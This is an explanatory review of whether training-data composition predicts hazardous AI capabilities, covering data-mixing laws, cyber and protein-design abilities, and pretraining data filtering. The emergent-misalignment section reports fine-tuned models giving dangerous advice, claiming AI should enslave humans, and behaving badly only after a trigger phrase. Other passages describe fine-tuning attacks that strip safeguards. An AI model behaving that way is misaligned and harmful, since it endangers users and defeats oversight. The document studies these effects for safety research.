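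One of their checks shows why small shares of training data are hard to interpret. Their larger text models predicted Python about as well as if they had trained on an amount of it equal to 0.3% of the text. To test whether the text already contained that much Python, the team added another 0.3%. If hidden Python had been the whole explanation, the effective amount should have doubled, but it rose by a factor of 4.5. Most of the original effect was therefore transfer from text, and the added Python had far more influence than its 0.3% share suggested.

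*An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) uses a different formula for the loss:

$$L(p,f)=(G+A\,p^{-\alpha})f^{-\beta}+E,$$

where $f$ is the amount of fine-tuning data, $p$ is the number of pretraining tokens plus one, and the other letters are constants fitted separately from those above. The term with $A$ shrinks as pretraining grows, while the term with $G$ does not. Comparing this loss with that of a network without pretraining, for which $p=1$, shows that pretraining multiplies the fine-tuning data by

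$$\left(\frac{G+A}{G+A\,p^{-\alpha}}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

If $A$ is three times $G$ and $\beta$ is 0.5, this factor cannot exceed 16, however long the pretraining. It also does not depend on the amount of fine-tuning data, whereas in Hernandez and colleagues' law the benefit shrinks as that amount grows. The two laws therefore give very different forecasts far from the data used to fit them.

### Laws for mixtures of data

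Data-mixing laws come closer to the question because the shares themselves are inputs. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixing Laws*, proposed the form

$$L_i(h)=c_i+k_i\exp\Big(\sum_j t_{ij}h_j\Big),$$

where $L_i$ is the loss on subject $i$, and $t_{ij}$ is negative if training on subject $j$ lowers that loss. Take a mixture of code and prose, and suppose that for the loss on code $c=1.5$, $k=1.5$, $t=-2$ for code and $t=-0.5$ for prose. With 10% code the forecast loss is 2.28, and with 50% it is 1.93. In practice, developers estimate the constants from many small training runs, then choose a mixture for a large one.

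*Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* (2025) extends the approach to predict loss from each subject's share of the training data, the size of the network and the amount of training. The target does not have to be one of the training subjects, so in principle it could be a set of texts about exploiting software. But each target needs its own fitted law, which requires measuring the loss on that target. A developer can therefore use the method only for a hazard that someone has already thought of and collected examples of.

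The theory behind these laws is less advanced on this point. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) derives a model that predicts losses under different mixtures with little error, but mainly for subjects in the training data. It leaves unseen subjects and performance on actual tasks to future work. It also assumes that the tails of the subjects, roughly their rarer contents, do not overlap. This assumption works well for predicting loss on the training subjects, but it leaves out one way that training on one subject could help with another.

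Even a perfect forecast of loss would not be enough to predict how often an attack succeeds. If an attack takes 20 steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time, independently of the others, it completes the whole attack 12% of the time. At 97% per step, it succeeds 54% of the time. A modest improvement in prediction can therefore look like a sudden new ability. Hernandez and colleagues note that simple equations are easier to find for loss than for accuracy on a task. Later training adds more uncertainty. In Fan and colleagues' experiments, a data mixture's scores before fine-tuning correlated only moderately with its scores afterwards. General ability is not a safe substitute for a direct forecast, since it predicted robot control poorly.

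### Did Anthropic train Claude Mythos to attack computers?

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and limited its release because of its skill at attacking software. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) describe that skill as a step-change over earlier models. An exploit is a program or input that uses a flaw in software to attack it. The researchers were most worried by Mythos's ability to combine partial exploits into a complete attack.

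The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also found Mythos more capable than earlier models, though models in this field were already improving fast. Two years earlier, the best models could barely complete beginners' tasks. When AISI told Mythos to attack vulnerable networks and gave it access to them, it carried out multi-stage attacks.

Anthropic said it had not explicitly trained the model for these abilities and called them "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy." *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, makes the stronger claim that Anthropic did not train the model on any security-related tasks.

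The stronger version does not follow from what Anthropic said. A company might train a model to find and repair bugs to make it better at programming. Many of those bugs would be security flaws, but the company would still not have explicitly trained the model to attack systems. Large collections of web text and code also contain published vulnerability reports and the patches that fixed the flaws. Anthropic's statement describes its aim and does not specify how much of the training data dealt with security.

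This transfer isn't surprising in the sense used so far either, because the two subjects overlap. A programmer has to work out what code really does before exploiting a flaw in it or repairing one. Some benefit to attacks from training on code was therefore to be expected, but it was hard to foresee how large the benefit would be and when it would appear.

Results from other models do not show where Mythos Preview's cybersecurity skill came from. Epoch AI, a research group, reports that sceptics point to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which matched Mythos Preview on a range of cybersecurity tests. This is consistent with Anthropic's account, since the two companies assembled their data separately, but it is equally consistent with both having trained their models on security problems.

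By contrast, Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released soon after Mythos Preview, was more capable than Opus 4.6 overall but about the same at cybersecurity, according to the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*. So an improvement in general ability does not always bring an equal improvement in cyberattack skills. However, Anthropic had experimented with holding these skills back during training, so Opus 4.7 does not show how much they would have improved otherwise.

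Anthropic has not published how much of Mythos's training data covers each subject or which tasks it used for reinforcement learning. Without this information, outsiders cannot tell whether the model's skill with exploits came from ordinary code, text about security, or direct practice. They also cannot fit a mixing law or check one against the result. A list of training documents would not be enough, because a model learns from its own attempts during reinforcement learning. Exploits suit reinforcement learning well because a program can check whether an attack worked.

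### Proteins designed by a general model

In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* described general-purpose models that design proteins by reasoning and writing code. To design a small protein that would attach to IL-7Rα, a receptor on immune cells, a model proposed how the two proteins might interact, then wrote and ran code to explore shapes that would allow that interaction. The same skill could be useful in medicine or help someone make a harmful protein.

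A partner company, Onava, made and tested the proteins. The Japanese news site oaoage gives the results for each target in *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026). Of 322 small proteins, 35 (10.9%) attached to their intended target, including 18 for one target and only one for another.

The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng), in *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026), compares the 10.9% with the 19% in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised protein-design model. It also reports a second experiment that kept known structures and changed their sequences. Of 182 redesigned sequences for the binding loops of six small antibodies, 128 attached to their target.

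In the first experiment, GPT-6.2 designed only the three-dimensional shapes. Specialised models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and chose which candidates to test. The computer tests in the table measure other parts of the job.

| Task | OpenAI's models | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|
| Building a protein around a fixed structure | 43.7% (unreleased research model) | 27.8% (RFdiffusion) |
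| Designing a protein with a given overall fold | 18.9% | 17.1% (Proteina) |
| Fitting small molecules to proteins | 93% (GPT-6.2) | 50% (DiffDock-L) |

On the first of these tasks, GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion, according to Ifeng. OpenAI's models were weak at predicting a protein's whole structure from its sequence, according to oaoage. This pattern would have been hard to predict from the share of biology in the training data, because the same data produced excellent results on one protein task and poor results on another.

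OpenAI claims that the models generate the designs without calling specialised tools. That claim is about how the models are used and doesn't cover how much protein data they saw in training. Scientific papers, files of known structures and the source code of design programs could all have contributed to this skill. OpenAI acknowledges that memorisation may have affected some of the tests. The results therefore show that a general model can do specialist work, but they cannot show that the skill came from unrelated text.

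OpenAI trained an earlier model, GPT-4b micro, on protein sequences together with information about their evolution and function. Loss and protein benchmark scores improved predictably as the model and dataset grew, so the team could work out the design on small models before training the final one. Forecasting worked because the developers had deliberately included protein data and were measuring performance on protein tasks. However, they warned that computer tests of protein models are often of limited value, because a better score may not mean a more useful protein.

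### When a narrow dataset changes behaviour

Training can also change what a model tends to do with abilities it already has. Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning it. The resulting model also behaved badly in conversations unrelated to programming, with responses including dangerous advice and claims that AI should enslave humans. About 20% of its answers to a selected set of open questions were of this kind, while the original model gave none.

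The controls matter a great deal for forecasting. The effect did not appear when the assistant supplied secure code, and it almost vanished when the assistant gave the same flawed code to users who had asked for it for a computer security class. An inventory of the training data would list both flawed datasets as programming exercises with vulnerabilities, in equal amounts, but the datasets differed in what the examples implied about the assistant's intentions.

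Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, produced the same effect by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous tips on extreme sports. Up to 40% of their models' answers were misaligned, and the effect appeared even in a model with only half a billion weights. It is therefore not limited to code or to large models.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for the cause inside the network. They found patterns of activity that correspond to kinds of character, including a "toxic persona" that became more active after the harmful fine-tuning. Strengthening this pattern made a model's answers worse, and suppressing it improved them. Fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to restore normal behaviour. On this account, the model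 had learned from pretraining text how malicious characters talk, and the harmful fine-tuning made it more likely to talk like one.

Emergent misalignment is weak evidence that unrelated data can create a dangerous skill, because GPT-4o could already write insecure code and imitate a villain. But it is good evidence that counting the subjects in training data does not predict how a model will use its skills. A few thousand examples, a tiny amount compared with pretraining, changed GPT-4o's behavior on subjects the examples didn't cover.

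### Is an inventory of the data enough?

The argument against relying on an inventory of training data is that training on one task can improve a model at another, and nobody can yet predict which subjects will help with which tasks. A model might therefore be dangerous even if its training data contains nothing on the dangerous subject. Experiments on ordinary skills support the claim that these effects cannot yet be predicted. Researchers who controlled the whole training mixture still disagreed about whether more code helps or harms mathematics, so there is little reason to be confident in similar predictions about cyberattack capabilities.

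Transfer between very distant subjects has been small wherever researchers measured it carefully. Text pretraining gave a fully fine-tuned GPT-2 no advantage on CIFAR-10 once Rothermel and colleagues had tuned the learning rates. Pretraining on random tokens prepared a model to control a simulated walker at least as well as pretraining on Wikipedia did. In Fittschen and colleagues' experiments, most of the head start from earlier training on text had disappeared after 100 million words. None of this transfer supplied specialist facts. Making a particular toxin requires knowing its structure and how to produce it, which a model can't learn from practice at matching brackets.

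This is a good answer to the fear that any training data might produce any dangerous capability. It is much less reassuring about the hazards developers worry about most, because these are close to subjects that nearly every large training set contains. Attacking software is a kind of programming, and protein design draws on chemistry, geometry and code. Transfer to these capabilities is more comparable to transfer from English to Python, which was worth hundreds of times the fine-tuning data, than to transfer from Wikipedia to walking.

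Missing facts are also a weaker barrier than they look, because a user can put documents in the prompt, let the model search the web, or fine-tune it. In Hernandez and colleagues' example, language pretraining made 300,000 characters of Python, about as much text as a short book, as useful as over a hundred million would have been without it. If something similar holds for hazardous subjects, a model whose training data lacked them could still learn a lot from a small amount supplied later.

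An inventory of the training data is probably more useful for predicting which facts a model knows than which skills it has. Ruis and colleagues often found the answer in the documents that most influenced a factual reply, but almost never in those that most influenced reasoning. A developer who knows that a protocol is absent from the data has some reason to expect that the model cannot recite it, but much less reason to expect that the model cannot work out part of it. Researchers can test this directly by removing dangerous material and retraining the model.

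### What laboratories measure instead

The large developers base their safety decisions on tests of trained models, not on forecasts from data composition. The system card Anthropic published with Mythos Preview covers tests required by the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, tests of cybersecurity skill and an assessment of the model's behaviour. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets capability thresholds that call for stronger safeguards. OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at the highest threshold for cybersecurity, "Critical". Without its usual safeguards, the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous leading model, had scored 78.5%.

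Outside testers work in much the same way. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes tests of biological skill with OpenAI's content filters switched off. The model beat every earlier model on three of four knowledge tests. It also did well at practical work such as reproducing published biological AI tools and running protein-design procedures. Such tests do not require knowing where a skill came from, so they are more useful than an inventory of the training data when that data is secret.

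Safeguards can prevent the public from using some of a model's capabilities. Anthropic released one model in two forms, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Fable 5, the version for general use, has extra safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. Because the two share the same training, an inventory of their training data would not show this difference.

A reliable forecast would avoid two problems with testing. A dangerous model has to exist before anyone can test it, and someone could steal it. A test can also miss behaviour that appears only under particular conditions. Betley and colleagues trained a model to write flawed code only after a certain trigger phrase, and its bad behaviour on other tasks also appeared only with the trigger.

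Finally, models become too capable for existing tests to measure further gains. Once a model scores 100% on ExploitBench, a stronger successor cannot score higher. Astra's 42.4% on the harder ExploitGym leaves more room for higher scores for now. The shortage of hard tests also affects forecasts that extrapolate from earlier models' scores. Anthropic's index of general ability, which combines many benchmarks, had been rising 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast as before when Mythos Preview appeared, depending on when one assumes the acceleration began.

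## Does removing dangerous material from the training data remove the capability?

Data filtering means removing selected material from a training set before training. It is the most direct way to test whether the composition of the training data determines what a model can do. If a capability depends only on documents about its own subject, removing them should remove the capability, but if other subjects also contribute through transfer, the model should keep part of it.

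### How a filtering experiment works

The experimenter defines the hazard, usually with a list of topics or a set of example documents. A classifier scores every document in the training set, and the experimenter replaces those that score above a threshold with harmless text. The experimenter then trains one model on the filtered data and an otherwise identical model on the original data, and tests both on the hazardous subject and on general ability.

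Classifiers miss some hazardous documents and flag some harmless ones. Suppose that 10,000 documents in a set of a million are hazardous, and that a classifier catches 95% of them but also flags 2% of the harmless ones. Filtering then removes 9,500 hazardous documents and 19,800 harmless ones, and leaves 500 hazardous ones. A lower threshold would catch more of those 500 but remove more harmless text.

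On a multiple-choice test, the share of the capability that survives is

$$\text{share}=\frac{S_{\text{filtered}}-S_{\text{chance}}}{S_{\text{unfiltered}}-S_{\text{chance}}},$$

where $S$ is the test score. A share above zero does not prove transfer from other subjects, because the classifier may have missed some documents, or the model may be guessing from the wording of the answers.

### Training a model without hazardous biology

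O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each. They flagged every document with at least two terms from a list typical of hazardous biology. Their strong filter removed all flagged documents, which made up 8.42% of the main training set and 9.36% of a smaller set for the final stage of training. Their weak filter did the same for the main set, but in the final stage it passed flagged documents to a classifier and removed 4.96% of the smaller set. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

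The hazard test was WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on fairly harmless knowledge that stands in for knowledge useful in making biological weapons. The test is seriously flawed because always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The unfiltered model had trained only until it passed 50%. The team therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. They also made a version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others.

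The filtered models scored at about chance on that version. They also did worse than the unfiltered model on ordinary multiple choice, but by a smaller margin. The team found no loss of unrelated abilities. The other 90% of the documents therefore contributed little of this knowledge.

Further training showed the knowledge was missing, not merely hidden. The team compared filtering with circuit breaking, a method applied after pretraining that scrambles a model's internal activity on hazardous text. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles soon undid circuit breaking but had no effect on the filtered models' biology scores. The filtered models also withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens about the removed subject, over ten times as much as earlier methods could resist.

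That is a lot of text, but the computation costs less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues think finding good data would be the harder part for an attacker. They note that building the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000.

The filtered models could still use the missing information when it was in the prompt. The team wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when given each question with its abstract. Filtering had removed the facts but not the ability to read a technical passage and answer questions about it. Circuit breaking did impair this ability, so the two methods complement each other, but no combination withstood every attack the team tried.

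O'Brien and colleagues also fine-tuned the filtered models on false biology documents to suppress the capability further, but this often raised the models' scores. They suspect that biology-like text helped the models exploit shortcuts in the tests. Even careful tests of this kind may therefore measure more than factual knowledge.

### Filtering at Anthropic and OpenAI

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, ran a similar experiment at Anthropic, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They trained pairs of models on equal numbers of documents. Filtering lowered the score on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant loss on general tests. Random guessing would score 25%, so 5.8 of the original 8.7 points above chance remained, or 67%.

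This effect is much weaker than the one O'Brien and colleagues found, but the unfiltered model scored only 8.7 points above chance, so there was little knowledge to remove. The experiment also does not show how much of the remaining score came from transfer and how much from documents the classifier missed.

The results depended heavily on the choice of classifier. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given a written description of the hazard, was the most accurate classifier on artificial test documents. But when the team added it as a second check after a smaller classifier, the filtered model's hazard score rose slightly above the unfiltered model's. Real web documents probably differ from the artificial ones, so judging a classifier requires training a model on the data it filters and testing that model.

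OpenAI tried to make a finished model as dangerous as possible. Anyone can download and fine-tune the weights of its gpt-oss models. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained gpt-oss on biology tasks with web browsing, and on security contests in which the player breaks into a practice system. The resulting models did worse than OpenAI's o3, which was below the company's "High" risk level in both fields. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), another open model already scored at or near gpt-oss-120b's level on most of the biology tests.

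OpenAI filtered hazardous biosecurity material out of the pretraining data for gpt-oss (Fortune, 2025), and the models stayed below the "High" risk threshold in that area. But OpenAI did not publish a comparison with an unfiltered version, so this result does not show that filtering kept the risk down. The models also stayed below "High" in cybersecurity, which the filter did not target. A general lack of ability would explain both results, and a more capable model with the same filter might have crossed the threshold.

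### Filtering words instead of documents

A document that is harmless as a whole can still teach a model something hazardous. Although GPT-2's developers kept only English documents, the model learned some French from phrases quoted in them. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore filtered individual tokens. In one version, they replaced each flagged token with a placeholder. In another, the model could read the token but was not trained to predict it.

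Researchers used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, filtering it from the training data while trying to preserve the models' knowledge of biology. Their largest models trained on filtered data, with 1.8 billion weights, scored near chance on two medical exams. Filtering individual tokens reduced knowledge of biology less than filtering whole documents did, for the same loss of medical ability.

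Rathi and Radford found that, after token filtering, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. After document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. These ratios look dramatic partly because prediction improves slowly with more computation. If prediction loss were proportional to $C^{-0.05}$, where $C$ is computation, cutting computation 7,000-fold would raise the loss by only 56%. The exam results are better evidence that the filter removed usable knowledge.

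Filtering works much less well when the labels are poor. When Rathi and Radford randomly flipped some of their classifier's labels, even a small increase in errors made filtering substantially less effective. A stricter threshold partly compensated but made the model somewhat worse at other subjects. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) identifies obtaining good labels at scale as the critical challenge for filtering.

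In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) tested filtering with half the labels missing. The filtered models predicted text on the withheld subjects as well as an unfiltered model that had completed 85% of its training. With their own method, GRAM, the equivalent figure was 60%. GRAM adds a small removable module to each feedforward layer for every hazardous subject, and directs most of what the network learns about that subject into its module. Deleting the module has much the same effect as filtering, so one training run can replace several.

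### Do larger models fill in the gaps?

So far, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models has grown with model size, even though a larger model might be better at working out what the filter removed. Rathi and Radford found this for medicine, and Roland and colleagues found it for nuclear physics, cybersecurity papers and the programming language Lisp, in models from 50 million to 5 billion weights. Roland and colleagues suggest that small models mostly learn general patterns of language, which they can get from any text, while larger ones learn more that is specific to each subject.

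Roland and colleagues point out that larger filtered models are still better than smaller ones at the withheld subjects, even as the gap between filtered and unfiltered models grows. For safety, this absolute level of capability matters more than the gap. Suppose a small model has a loss of 3.0 on a hazardous subject without filtering and 3.1 with it, while a large model has a loss of 2.2 without filtering and 2.5 with it. The gap has tripled, but the large filtered model still predicts hazardous text better than the small unfiltered one.

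Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, measured how much of larger models' improvement on viral proteins comes from other data. They trained models on protein sequences with and without viral ones, had them rank mutations by effect, and scored the rankings by their correlation with laboratory measurements. The correlation for viral proteins rose by 0.196 between the smallest unfiltered model and the largest, which had 3 billion weights, compared with 0.071 for models trained without viral sequences.

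On viral proteins, the filtered models gained 36% as much from greater size as the unfiltered ones did (95% confidence interval 13% to 60%). On non-viral proteins, they gained 99% as much. Some knowledge of viral proteins thus comes from proteins in general, but most of the improvement needed viral data. Transfer between virus families was also weak, since removing only some families from the training data mostly made the models worse at those families alone.

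Further training on the removed sequences restored nearly all of the lost performance and cost less than $80 in computing, even for the largest model. O'Brien and colleagues describe the problem of finding data, but an attacker would not face it here because the sequences are public. All these results come from one training run per condition.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried to make the removed capability harder to recover. During pretraining on filtered data, they added steps that trained the model to predict medical text poorly. A model with a billion weights then needed over 20 times as much medical text as an ordinary filtered model to catch up with an unfiltered one.

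### Facts that no document states

A filter checks each document separately, so it cannot catch a fact that emerges only from many documents together. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein and colleagues tested whether language models can recover such facts by fine-tuning a model on distances between an unnamed city and known ones. For example, one document might say the city is 340 kilometres from London, which leaves a circle of possible locations. A second document giving 1,050 kilometres from Madrid would leave two points, and a third giving 880 kilometres from Berlin would identify the city. The model could say that the city was Paris and answer further questions about it, without any of the distances in its prompt and without writing out its reasoning.

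Other models trained on single coin tosses could identify whether the coin was biased. Models trained on pairs of numbers could describe the function that connected them. For example, a model trained on pairs such as (2, 7) and (5, 16) might learn the rule $3x+1$, and then work backward from 16 to 5.

The ability to infer hidden facts was unreliable, particularly in smaller models and for more complex patterns. The task was also easier than it would be in ordinary pretraining, because the team built each training set around a single hidden fact. In ordinary pretraining data, hints about a censored fact would be rare, inconsistent and mixed with billions of unrelated sentences. The experiments show that a model can still learn a fact after every explicit statement of it has been removed, but they don't show how often a model would reconstruct something dangerous.

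Models can also learn a behaviour from descriptions of it. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) recounts an earlier experiment in which a model was trained on descriptions of a fictional chatbot called Pangolin that speaks German. When asked to act as Pangolin, the model answered in German. A filter that removed only examples of German conversation would have left those descriptions in the training data.

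### Biology, software and the limits of filtering

The results so far suggest a distinction between capabilities that need rare facts, such as making a particular toxin, and those built from common skills, such as finding a flaw in a program. Filtering should work better against the first kind, because few documents contain the facts about the toxin, while a model can learn to follow what a program does from almost any large collection of code.

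The biology experiments support half of this prediction. Removing a tenth of the documents brought recall of specialist facts close to chance, but the models could still use those facts when given them in a prompt. The protein models allow a finer comparison, because the type of question changes while the training data and the proteins' origin stay the same. In the larger models, filtering harmed predictions of viral fitness (how well a virus functions) more than predictions of stability (how well a protein holds its shape). Maiwald and colleagues take this as a sign that some predictions transfer better from non-viral proteins. A plausible reason is that all proteins fold according to the same physics, while fitness depends more on the particular virus.

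Filtering has also changed models' behaviour less than their knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found that models another team had trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful content were not consistently harder to fine-tune into bad behaviour than models trained on unfiltered data. They suggest that being rude or complying with a harmful request requires no precise knowledge, so removing examples from the training data leaves a model able to do both.

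The evidence on software is much weaker. Roland and colleagues trained some models without "cybersecurity" data, but this category consisted of research papers on security, networks and operating systems. Ordinary code still made up about 15% of every model's training data, and the test measured only how well the models predicted text like the withheld papers. A model could do badly on that test and still be good at finding flaws in programs.

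A proper test would remove vulnerability reports, security papers and known exploits from the training data, keep ordinary code, and compare the filtered model with an otherwise identical unfiltered model on real security tasks. None of these experiments does that. The models would have to be large enough to attempt the tasks. Rathi and Radford could not get useful results even on medical exams from models with fewer than 1.8 billion weights, and finding and exploiting a flaw takes many more steps than answering an exam question.

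Such a filter would probably remove less capability in software security than in biology. The prompt contains the program under attack, which supplies many of the facts the model needs, as the abstracts did in O'Brien and colleagues' test. Later reinforcement learning on programming tasks could also rebuild the missing skills. Anthropic says Mythos Preview's skill with exploits came from general improvements in coding and reasoning. If that is right, removing security documents would have left much of that skill in place.

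The distinction is one of degree, though. Attacks on software can depend on obscure details of a particular system, which a filter could remove from the training data. Biological work also needs skills such as planning and troubleshooting, which WMDP-Bio does not test. A model that scores low on that test lacks certain facts, but it might still be useful to someone who already has them.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as open questions whether filtering can limit closely linked capabilities, such as attacking and defending computers, and whether dangerous capabilities can emerge from data that a filter has approved. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* raises a similar worry that some hazardous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate.

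*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives a more optimistic assessment, calling changes to pretraining data an effective way to limit hazardous knowledge. The experiments support this for factual knowledge in fairly small models. The largest language model in a detailed public comparison had 6.9 billion weights, and O'Brien and colleagues did not train it to be competitive, even with other models of its size. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any of its Claude models.

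The gap between filtered and unfiltered models may keep growing in much larger models, as it has up to 5 billion weights. Rathi and Radford warn that it could also shrink, if very capable models can learn a subject from the few examples the filter misses or from a handful supplied in the prompt. Several leading developers already filter their pretraining data and could settle the question. But when O'Brien and colleagues reviewed those developers' public statements in 2025, they found no precise account of what any company had removed, how much, or how it had checked the result.
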